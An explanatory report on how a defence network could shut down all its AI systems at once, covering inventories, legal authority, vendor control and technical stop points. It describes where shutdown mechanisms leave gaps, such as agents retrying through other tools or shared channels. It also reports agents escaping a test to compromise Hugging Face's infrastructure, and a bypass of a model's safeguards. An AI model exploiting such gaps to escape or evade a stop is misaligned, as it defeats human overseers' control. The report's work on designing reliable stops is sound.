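# Emergency shutdown of all AI systems in a defence network

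## What would be shut down, and what depends on it?

A lockdown is an emergency order that stops every artificial intelligence (AI) system in a military network at once, or every system outside a named list of exceptions. Armed forces use AI to draft documents, sort intelligence, suggest targets, guard computer networks, move supplies and steer drones, so a lockdown would affect clerks and weapon crews at the same time. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, where auditors, legislators and the trade press track the Pentagon's AI systems.

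Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the House of Representatives from Florida, called for the Pentagon to be able to switch off the AI inside US defences. Two Russian state outlets reported her remarks, made to Fox News, on 12 September 2026. RT en Español's *Congresista pide al Pentágono incorporar un "interruptor de apagado"* (2026) quotes her as asking for safeguards in the systems that make up current US defence, so that there is an off switch. RIA Novosti's *Конгрессвумен Луна призвала Пентагон обеспечить возможность отключения ИИ* (2026) reports that she asked for safeguards in *all* such systems, so that the military can switch them off *immediately*. Both are translations, and her exact English wording is uncertain. Even the stronger version describes only a switch on each system. Shutting down the whole network would also require somebody to know where all the switches are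 and what would happen when the systems went off.

According to RT en Español, Luna also argued that only AI can fight AI, and that sending somebody with a machine gun to destroy it will not work. If she is right, a complete lockdown would take away the defender's best tool along with the threat, which is one reason to allow for a list of exceptions. A separate proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, goes beyond the military's own software. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office says it would give the US government power to shut down AI systems that threaten national security.

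There seems to be no public record of a full lockdown of a military network, though one on a classified network might well leave no public trace. The record does include narrower orders that are easy to confuse with a lockdown. Isolating a system disconnects only that system. A pause on new work forbids new deployments or tasks but lets anything already running continue. Grounding a fleet stops every vehicle of one type from operating, and most of them are parked when the order arrives. A lockdown covers systems that have nothing in common except that they contain AI, and many of them are in the middle of a task when it begins.

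### From office assistants to drones

General assistants have by far the most users. GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives staff access to commercial chat models, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, cited an official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it. About half a million, or roughly one in six personnel, seemed to use it almost every day. The same official estimated that some 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, cited a senior official for a weekly figure of more than 2 million. This conflicts with a running total of 1.7 million unless the two officials counted different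 things. The lower figure is better supported, because ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* also gives 1.7 million and specifies that these are unique users since launch.

Most of those people would get through a stop without much trouble, since somebody who loses a chat assistant can write the memo unaided. Stopping agents is riskier, because they are AI systems that act through tools, accounts and other software instead of only answering questions. A defence official said earlier in 2026 that the workforce had created 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil. In Hawaii, a Pentagon task force built more than 20 for sailors and helped to automate operational reporting and the preparation of briefings, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot*. An agent that stops halfway may leave a table half updated.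 A report may also fail to go out without anyone noticing for a while, because sending it was no longer anyone's job.

The next group is decision-support systems, which gather information for commanders and propose what to do with it. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which puts sensor data on a common map and helps staff to find and pass on targets. Harper, again citing a Pentagon official, put its users at more than 100,000. The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed ten of them, whose uses include identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Agent Network, one of the department's priority projects, would use AI agents in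 battle management, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.

An order to shut down a system like Maven would have to define beforehand what counts as AI. The models that pick out vehicles in images are AI, while the map, the message traffic and the database are ordinary software. If the order stops only the models, officers keep the map but no new marks appear on it, and analysts go back to searching the imagery by eye. If it stops the whole product, officers lose the map as well. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy offers little help, since it defined AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, which could be read to include a lot of software that nobody would consider switching off.

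Automated cyber defence watches network traffic and blocks or quarantines whatever looks hostile, often before an analyst can read the alert. When it stops, its most recent blocks may stay in place, but only human defenders and simpler filters remain to stop new attacks. Luna's remark about AI fighting AI is most relevant here, because a lockdown may also shut down the software that could spot a misbehaving agent.

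Logistics software forecasts demand for fuel and spare parts and plans how to move them. Shutting it down does little harm on the first day because the previous day's plan still works. The plan then becomes outdated, and shortages appear later and elsewhere. The distinction between logistics software and general assistants is also becoming less clear. According to ExecutiveGov, logisticians at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, could use ChatGPT to reconcile supply updates and draft transport requirements.

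Autonomy in vehicles and weapons is the only case where stopping the system can itself break something or kill someone. Every system needs a safe state, the condition it must reach after stopping so that the stop does no harm. A chat window reaches one as soon as it closes, but a drone in flight has to land, circle, fly home or come down somewhere, and its designers must have chosen which before the shutdown order arrives. The number of these machines may grow very fast. The budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, rose from $225 million for fiscal 2026 to $55 billion for fiscal 2027, a factor of more than 240, according to remarks in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. A request doesn't guarantee the funding or the machines. But Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment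 in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) notes that the use of such weapons is already growing, and describes a rapid escalation of military AI in the US war with Iran and the war between Russia and Ukraine.

### Commercial models on classified networks

These systems run on more than one network. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, based on the sensitivity of the information they may hold. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil have Level 5 accreditation, which covers controlled unclassified information. Level 6 covers material up to secret, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes Level 7 as being for highly restricted classified data.

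In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle) to bring their AI into its Level 6 and Level 7 environments. Anthropic was not among them; the administration had ordered its models out of government earlier in the year. Neither side has published the contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to company chiefs on 6 July to ask for details, complained that Congress knew little beyond that the contracts permit "lawful operational use". It is therefore unknown whether they deal with an emergency stop.

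An agreement also doesn't show that a model is running. In September, according to Harper's report, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, was still saying that the department would spread frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and into Special Access Programs, whose existence may itself be secret. For a lockdown, the spread of models to these networks matters more than the exact date. The military keeps the networks apart on purpose, so a model may exist as several separate copies, and stopping the unclassified copy doesn't stop the others. Each copy needs its own stop point, a place such as a network link or a model server where somebody can halt it. Fewer people know about the copies on more secret networks.

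### Dependency maps

Knowing what the systems are is half of the matter. The other half is who would miss them. A dependent is a unit, process or machine that cannot do its work normally without a given AI system, and a dependency map is a way to find all of them. Each system or unit is a point on the map, and an arrow runs from each supplier to whatever uses its output. A small example has four points:

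Model server → targeting tool → planning cell → air tasking schedule

The model server is the computer that runs an AI model. It feeds a targeting tool, which suggests targets. Officers in the planning cell check the suggestions and match them with aircraft, and their work goes into the squadrons' flying schedule.

Suppose a lockdown stops the server at 06:00 and the tool stops immediately. The planning cell has six hours' worth of checked targets, so it can work until noon. If the squadrons' schedule is filled 24 hours ahead, it first falls short at noon the next day, 30 hours after the stop. These numbers are invented, but the method is general. Along a single chain, the delay before a dependent is affected is the sum of the reserves before it (here 0 + 6 + 24 hours). If a dependent needs several inputs together, the first to run out sets the delay. If any one of several inputs would be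 enough, the last to run out sets it, and the dependent may never be affected if one of those inputs involves no AI.

The squadrons at the end of this chain may never have used an AI system. If a survey asks whether they depend on one, they will honestly answer no. Only someone who traces the arrows back from the squadrons can find the dependence, and a single missing arrow hides everything beyond it. If the diagram omits the link between the tool and the planning cell, both the cell and the schedule drop off the list of dependents.

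A map of the network's AI dependencies is most likely to miss those created by someone outside the military. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) contrasts agency-directed with vendor-driven ways of acquiring AI. An office that asks for an AI tool knows that it has one. It is much less likely to know when a vendor adds AI unasked, for instance when a routine update adds AI search to a document system that the office has used for years. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that "AI is getting put into everything" and that this scared him. He was worried about a shortage of computing capacity, but the spread of AI is just as much a problem for anyone who has to map the dependencies.

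Contractors also hold much of the knowledge about how the parts connect. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that in July the department gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for integration work on the War Data Platform, which the same Pentagon office supports alongside Maven. The order covers data operations, tool integration, cybersecurity and the service desk, so Accenture's engineers may well be the people who know which tool uses which data feed.

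A new dependency of this sort is now forming. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment, which uses AI to help decide how secret a piece of information is. Hundreds of specially designated officials have historically made the original classification decisions. If the pilot succeeds, the system is to become the single authoritative reference for all such decisions across the department. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, asked the Pentagon which AI models the system uses and got no immediate answer. Anyone who later needs an official ruling on whether a document may go to an ally would then depend on an AI model without knowing which one it is.

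### The inventory

A lockdown order can cover only the systems on the list behind it. Even if each of the 300-odd projects that GAO counted had a 99 per cent chance of being listed, independently of the others, which is a generous assumption, an average of three would be missing, and the chance of a complete list would be about 5 per cent. A missing project might be the system that caused the emergency. Links can be missed too. If the map records each link with a probability of 90 per cent, all three links of the small chain above appear only 73 per cent of the time. Real omissions would cluster, because a secret programme hides all of its systems together, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

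A commander could do without the list by cutting off whole networks, but that would also stop every ordinary program on them, and nobody would know who depended on the AI systems. For example, closing GenAI.mil might stop all 100,000 agents on it at once, so a list used only for stopping them would need just one entry for the platform. But somebody would have to know what each agent was doing to work out who needs a replacement the next morning.

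Public evidence about the quality of the Pentagon's AI inventory is thin and mostly indirect. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the department's first inventory left out classified activities, and that no plan set out how to complete it. GAO has since closed its recommendation on the plan because the department produced a roadmap with milestones and dates, but the roadmap doesn't show that the inventory itself is complete. The Defense Department is also exempt from the requirement for civilian agencies to submit an inventory of AI uses, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI across the government.

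GAO's report of 14 October 2026 on responsible use of AI offers some evidence of the capacity to keep an inventory up to date, though it did not set out to measure the inventory itself. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's own implementation plan were incomplete as of April. A working council that brings the department's components together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. KJZZ reports that three of the ten project officials in the survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system, its inventory entry will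 go out of date the first time a contractor changes the model.

Anyone searching the files for systems that a shutdown should cover will have to look under both "AI" and "super intelligence" (or "SI"). In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told federal agencies to use the new term in place of "AI". Marine Corps guidance treats the term as covering the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, and the order leaves existing contracts unchanged. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that outside experts have urged the Pentagon to share more about the renamed office, as its predecessor did.

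Two bills in Congress would fill part of the gap. A bipartisan Senate bill would create new reporting requirements for commercial frontier models in Pentagon use (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, October 2026). The defence bill that the House passed on 22 July includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures*, 2026). Incident reports are useful, though they tend to expose a dependency only after it has failed. GAO recommended in 2022 that the department define what each of its parts is responsible for in AI work. That recommendation remains open, and in August 2026 officials expected to finish the guidance by April 2027.

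## Who may order the shutdown, and who is able to carry it out?

Even with a complete inventory, the official who gives a shutdown order can rarely carry it out alone. Giving the order requires legal authority, while carrying it out requires technical ability, meaning the access and knowledge needed to stop the system. A general may have the authority to halt a model but no account on the server that runs it. An engineer at the company that hosts the server might be able to halt the model with one command, but would probably breach a contract by doing so on a hunch.

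The authority to order a shutdown and the ability to carry it out are generally divided among five parties as follows, though a contract or a classified order may change this for a particular system.

| Party | Authority | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | May order subordinates to stop using a system | Can stop machines that the unit operates, but rarely a distant model server |
| Pentagon chief information officer | Sets security policy for the department's networks, under which officials may withdraw a system's permission to operate | Depends on whoever runs each system |
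| Cyber defence command | May direct units to isolate or disconnect systems on Pentagon networks | Can cut network links, but can't halt a drone that flies on its own software |
| Cloud host | Acts under its contract, with no command authority | Can shut down servers and accounts that its own staff run |
| Model vendor | Acts under its contract, with no command authority | Can close a service on its own servers, but may have no route to a separate military copy |

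The defence secretary has authority over the first three and could order the whole department to stop using AI. No public rule seems to set out such an order in advance, or to give anyone below the secretary the power to issue it.

The more people a shutdown order must pass through, the more likely it is to be delayed. If an order needs five people in turn, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being reachable within the hour, all five will be reachable in only 77 per cent of emergencies. Giving each of them a stand-in who is just as reachable raises that to almost 99 per cent. Letting more people order a shutdown on their own also makes it faster, but it makes mistakes more likely. If 20 commanders could each order one, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so in error, there would be an 18 per cent chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in any given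 year. These figures are invented, but any plan has to balance the risk of delay against the risk of a mistaken shutdown.

### Weapons and their operators

The most specific public rules on deactivation are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, and apply only to weapons. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The controls of both must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and show them the system's state. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

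The directive also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, including that AI should be "governable". Under that principle, engineers must build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Three senior officials check the deactivation procedures before most new kinds of autonomous weapon enter service, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

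These rules cover individual weapons and give each weapon's operator control of the switch. They do not provide for a single order to stop all such weapons, or require every autonomous weapon to let an operator stop an attack in progress. Under the directive, "operator-supervised" weapons do allow this, but they are only one kind of autonomous weapon.

The directive doesn't cover most of what a lockdown would stop. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system, so a surveillance drone, a cyber-defence agent and a chat assistant are all exempt. Whether it covers targeting software is less clear. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. If the Pentagon took that view, a tool like Maven might have to meet the same deactivation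 rule as a missile.

Lost communications are a problem for a lockdown because a drone that has lost its link can't receive a stop order. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no separate rule of this kind, but it lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. Under the general requirement, which still applies, a weapon must break off or consult an operator only once the engagement has gone outside its limits. If it can't reach an operator at that point, it must break off. Even the 2012 rule allowed a weapon to continue against targets that someone had selected before the link failed. A lockdown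 would need something stricter, such as expiring permission, meaning authority to run that lapses unless someone renews it.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ran out on 3 September. In early December there was still no sign of a published revision, though the department may have issued one without publishing it. Within a week of the order, Senator Gallego (2026), in *Final Gallego Letter Directive 3000.09*, had warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured a more modest update of the definitions. Until a new text appears, the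 public rule on switching off a weapon is the one from January 2023.

The Pentagon also has a 2021 memo that covers AI in general. It lists six tenets of responsible AI, one of which encourages real-time monitoring. The memo has less force than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the congressional auditors' review of ten AI projects, told KJZZ that it is "not a department instruction". Four of the ten project officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

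### What NSPM-11 takes away from vendors

The order to revise the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The clause that matters most for a lockdown concerns vendors. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or some other method, that no company or enemy can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that service members depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that neither can "materially modify" such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

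It is unclear how much of the clause those last words govern. If they qualify only "materially modify", a vendor is not allowed any off switch, even one that it would use only on government instructions. If they qualify the whole list, a vendor may keep a switch that works only with government consent. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet from the same day, supports the second reading. In its summary, no entity may disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval". Engineers could build such a switch with two keys, so that the vendor's command has no effect until an official uses the second key.

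The difference matters in practice because a vendor's engineers may be the first to discover a dangerous fault in a model, and on the strict reading they could only warn the Pentagon and wait. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it. On either reading, somebody in government has to respond to the vendor, but the memorandum doesn't name the official who can give approval, and it sets no time limit for a reply.

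Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, predicts that the policy will turn into contract requirements. The memorandum's main sanction is to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with it. Agency heads can waive this for up to a year at a time, and must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. One refusal in an emergency might not amount to a pattern. Cancelling the contract afterwards would not help a unit that had already lost its system, so protection against that loss has to come from how the system is built.

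The clause restrains companies and enemies. It leaves the government free to switch off its own systems but doesn't require anyone to ensure that the government can do so. The memorandum requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, presumably including a shutdown. It also defines "AI incident response" as preparation, detection, analysis, remediation and recovery, but never uses the term in its public sections. The definition omits containment, a step in standard computer security guidance that means stopping the damage from spreading. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a governance policy for AI in national security systems, both within the same 90 days, and either could fill the gap.

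The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* goes further than NSPM-11. It calls for the government to keep the contractual and technical authority to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version or return to an earlier one, and to be able to continue essential operations if relations with the vendor break down. These demands are close to a specification for a lockdown, and they are much harder to meet than a ban on vendor switches because government staff would have to know how to run the model.

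### Could a vendor reach a model on a classified network?

The clause on vendors follows a public dispute with one of them. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the magazine calls "unprecedented coercive actions", which included designating the company a supply-chain risk. The government worries that a company that objects to a mission might cut off its model partway through, so NSPM-11 calls for a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". The vendors' defenders reply that a company cannot reach a copy of its model on a network closed to it, so whether the worry is justified depends on where the model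 runs.

If the military sends its requests to the vendor's own servers, the vendor can end the service at any time by no longer answering them. Most commercial chat services work this way, and the government's worry is fully justified in that case.

To put a model on a classified network, the vendor normally delivers its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and a cloud company or the military loads them onto servers inside the network. If those servers have no connection to the vendor, the vendor can't send them a shutdown command. The cloud company's staff may still be able to shut them down. Because the cloud company is also a commercial entity, the NSPM-11 clause would apply to it as much as to the vendor.

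Even then, the vendor may have slower kinds of influence. The software may need a licence key that expires, and the contract may give the vendor's engineers access for maintenance. The vendor could withhold updates, which would do no immediate harm but would leave known faults unrepaired. It could also train the next version to refuse certain tasks, and the military would find this out only by testing that version before installing it. None of these is a remote switch, but an expired key could have much the same effect.

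Whether a vendor can switch off a military AI system therefore depends on the system. A practical test would be to disconnect a copy from its vendor completely, keep the vendor's engineers away for longer than any licence lasts, and see whether it still works. The result would also help in planning a lockdown, because if the copy keeps running, the vendor can't stop it, and somebody inside the network must have the access and training to do so.

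### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after NSPM-11, which was meant to stop vendors from switching off military systems, another part of the government made one vendor, Anthropic, restrict its commercial models at short notice. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to a few cyber defenders and companies that run infrastructure, through a joint programme with the government. Filters called classifiers diverted requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

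On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how legal systems stop machines and software, reports that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. It cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. That seems to have been the government's deadline, so it doesn't show how long the shutdown took.

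The directive covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing access for everyone. The company explained that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A military lockdown could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an order stops all AI on a network except for missile defence, and one model server handles 1,000 requests an hour, 20 of them for missile defence. If each request is labelled with its mission, the server can answer those 20 and reject the other 980. Without labels, its operators must accept or reject all 1,000. The official who wrote the exception had the authority to make it, but the operators can't carry it out unless engineers added the labels beforehand.

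In the Anthropic case, the cyber defenders were in the same position as the missile-defence crew. The directive gave no reason to cut off American defenders, but they lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Perez cites a May update in which Anthropic said its cyber-defence programme had roughly fifty partner organisations, with more to come. There seems to be no public measure of how much the interruption harmed them. They could presumably go back to older models and ordinary security tools, an option some military units would not have.

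The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found the bypass, which let users identify security vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The bypass was real, since Anthropic later trained a classifier to block it, but outsiders can't judge how dangerous it was without the evidence the government withheld.

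The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and access resumed on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, with the new classifier in place. Perez thinks current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of conditional reopening.

The episode shows that a government can get a commercial model stopped very quickly when a single company runs it on servers it controls and obeys the order before disputing it. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a closed military network, where the vendor may have no access and several hosts may hold separate copies. In June the government also persuaded OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model, relying on voluntary agreements and over the company's protests. A commander may likewise need a contractor's cooperation, though not a subordinate's.

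### The AI Kill Switch Act

The June order was not based on any AI statute. An executive order on frontier AI, signed a week earlier, doesn't specify who may halt a model already in use, and it states that it does not authorise mandatory approval before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a clearer power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, as co-sponsor.

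According to Roll Call, the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep a working kill switch, and the Department of Homeland Security could fine those without one up to $2 million a day. The department could also order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that failed to comply would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

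Supporters say the bill would fill a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argued that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. A separate objection is that a mandatory switch would give attackers a target. The bill had not become law by early October, when Perez wrote that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI.

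The bill would probably not give anyone the power to order a lockdown of a military network. The orders would go to companies, and Homeland Security does not command the armed forces. Existing law on federal information security already makes the defence secretary responsible for the Pentagon's own systems, and NSPM-11 cites and keeps that division. The bill might still affect a military network indirectly, if a company had to stop every copy of a dangerous model and one ran on a Pentagon server. Much would depend on the agency's rules, since the agency must decide, among other things, which models could advance AI capabilities in national security.

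The bill would then fine a company that had no switch for its models, while NSPM-11 would require the Pentagon to ensure that the company had no switch for the copies that troops rely on. Both requirements can be met if the company controls only its public service and the military controls its own copies. But a shutdown order from Homeland Security would then leave the military copies running until the defence secretary gave a separate order, even if the fault were in the model's weights and therefore in every copy.

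### How often somebody stops a harmful system

Perez tested how often people stop harmful AI. He started with about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. Two language models from different laboratories coded each incident independently, using a protocol fixed in advance. They found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the incidents, which leaves about 240 in which someone stopped the system.

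The 80 per cent figure has two weaknesses. Two models trained on similar text may misread the same report in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had investigated the incident. The selection of cases also pushes the figure up, because a collection of harms is unlikely to include events where someone stopped the system before it did any harm. The data therefore can't show how often stops succeed, but they are better evidence about what was missing when harm occurred and nobody intervened.

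The results match the split between authority and ability. For informational, economic and societal harms, what was missing was mostly the legal or institutional power to order a stop. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical ability to carry one out. This pattern may not carry over to armed forces, because the incidents were not a sample of military systems. If it does, a lockdown would have the most trouble with drones and agents, because military commanders have plenty of authority to order a stop, but the order can't reach a machine that has no receiver for it.

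The owner of an AI system may have the authority and ability to shut it down but not know that the misbehaving system is theirs. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from, and it had no control over the agents themselves. OpenAI had the authority and access to shut them down, but it took another four days to trace the attack to its own test. A defence network can fail in the same way even if every system has an owner who can switch it off.

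Giving everyone a switch is not enough either. Perez's simplest case is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press and which needs no expertise. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. The riders had both the authority and the ability to stop the escalator, but doing so was nobody's job in particular. A military plan that lets any watch officer order a lockdown could have the same weakness, and officers might also hesitate for fear of disarming half a command by mistake.

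Perez also surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

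As a remedy, he proposes a duty to keep a working means of stopping an agentic system at every site where someone can halt it, together with emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on. In a defence network, that authority would mean a standing arrangement with the cloud hosts, so that an official could order them to shut down a group of servers without first finding out which vendor's model was on each one. The hosts' staff would need to know in advance whose order to accept and how to check that it was genuine.

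## How is a network-wide stop built?

Once the people who run the systems accept a shutdown order, they have to carry it out at particular stop points. An AI system usually has several, because a model can't act alone. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the email. An operator can therefore stop the model, the program or the account, and each choice leaves different parts of the system running.

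Perez counts at least six points where an agentic system can be stopped, from the model down to the electricity supply. No law or standard he surveyed covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for stopping a system at several points at once. For a military network, the main stop points are the network link, the credentials, the model server, the computing power and the machine the AI system controls.

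### What each stop point leaves running

Cutting the network link is usually the fastest method, because an administrator can block a system at a firewall or switch within seconds without knowing anything about its software. But the system keeps running. An agent continues working on any files it can reach on its side of the cut, and a drone keeps flying on its own software. The cut also stops ordinary traffic on the link, possibly including the next stop order and the report that the first one worked. It therefore makes sense to cut the link early for an agent that is spreading to other computers, but late for a drone that still needs instructions to land.

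Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or a service. Withdrawing them is more selective, since an administrator can halt one agent without interrupting the people on the same network. It can also take longer than expected, because many services check a key only at login and then issue a temporary pass, often valid for about an hour. An agent that has just logged in may carry on until the pass expires. Perez also notes that an agent cut off from one tool may try again, use another tool or find a different route. The main damage comes from shared accounts. If an agent and a payroll program use the same key, withdrawing it stops both.

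Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product of this kind from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft, which sells the product, claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

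Stopping the model server takes seconds, prevents any new output and does little damage to the server. However, everyone who shares the model loses access to it, and the programs that were calling it keep running. Those programs may already have issued instructions that other software will carry out, and some switch to a second model when the first doesn't respond. Stopping only the calling program leaves the model available to every other program that uses it.

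Switching off the computers, or their electricity supply, stops every program on them, including unrelated software. An orderly shutdown takes minutes, while cutting the power takes a moment but may corrupt logs that investigators need later. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shutting down AI confined to data centres is fairly straightforward. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers, and they suggest studying measures such as switching off parts of the electrical grid. A military network probably lies between these cases, with some models in a few large data centres and others on laptops and vehicles in the field.

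A switch on a machine the AI controls, such as a vehicle, a pump or a gun mount, can stop that machine directly, whatever the software is doing. Perez argues that the law should require a clearly marked manual control on equipment run by an agent, so that anyone present can stop it without a password. But somebody has to be present, which rules out most drones in flight, and crews have to stop the machines one at a time. The AI system also keeps running and may still control other machines.

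Most systems need a stop at at least two points. A lockdown may also have to close connections that nobody planned. In OpenAI's July incident, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Blocking the official links between them would have left this channel open.

None of these stops reverses what a system has already done, such as sending messages or altering records. For certain actions, Perez suggests a delay between the instruction and the irreversible step. Suppose a faulty supply agent places four orders a minute, and the ordering system holds each one for 15 minutes before sending it. If staff stop the agent and freeze the queue 40 minutes after the fault begins, the agent will have placed 160 orders. Staff can cancel the latest 60, which are still in the queue, but the other 100 have already gone out. A delay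 of this length is acceptable for spare parts but too long for missile defence.

### A stop channel without AI in it

The stop channel is everything that carries a shutdown order from the officer who gives it to the stop points, including the messages, the administrators' logins and the mechanisms that do the halting. If any part of it relies on a system that the order will stop, the lockdown may fail halfway. An order that withdraws every credential on a network might lock out administrators who still have servers to shut down. Automated cyber defence might treat a burst of shutdown commands as an attack and block them. Staff who use an AI tool to look up which server belongs to which mission would lose the tool while they still needed it for the shutdown.

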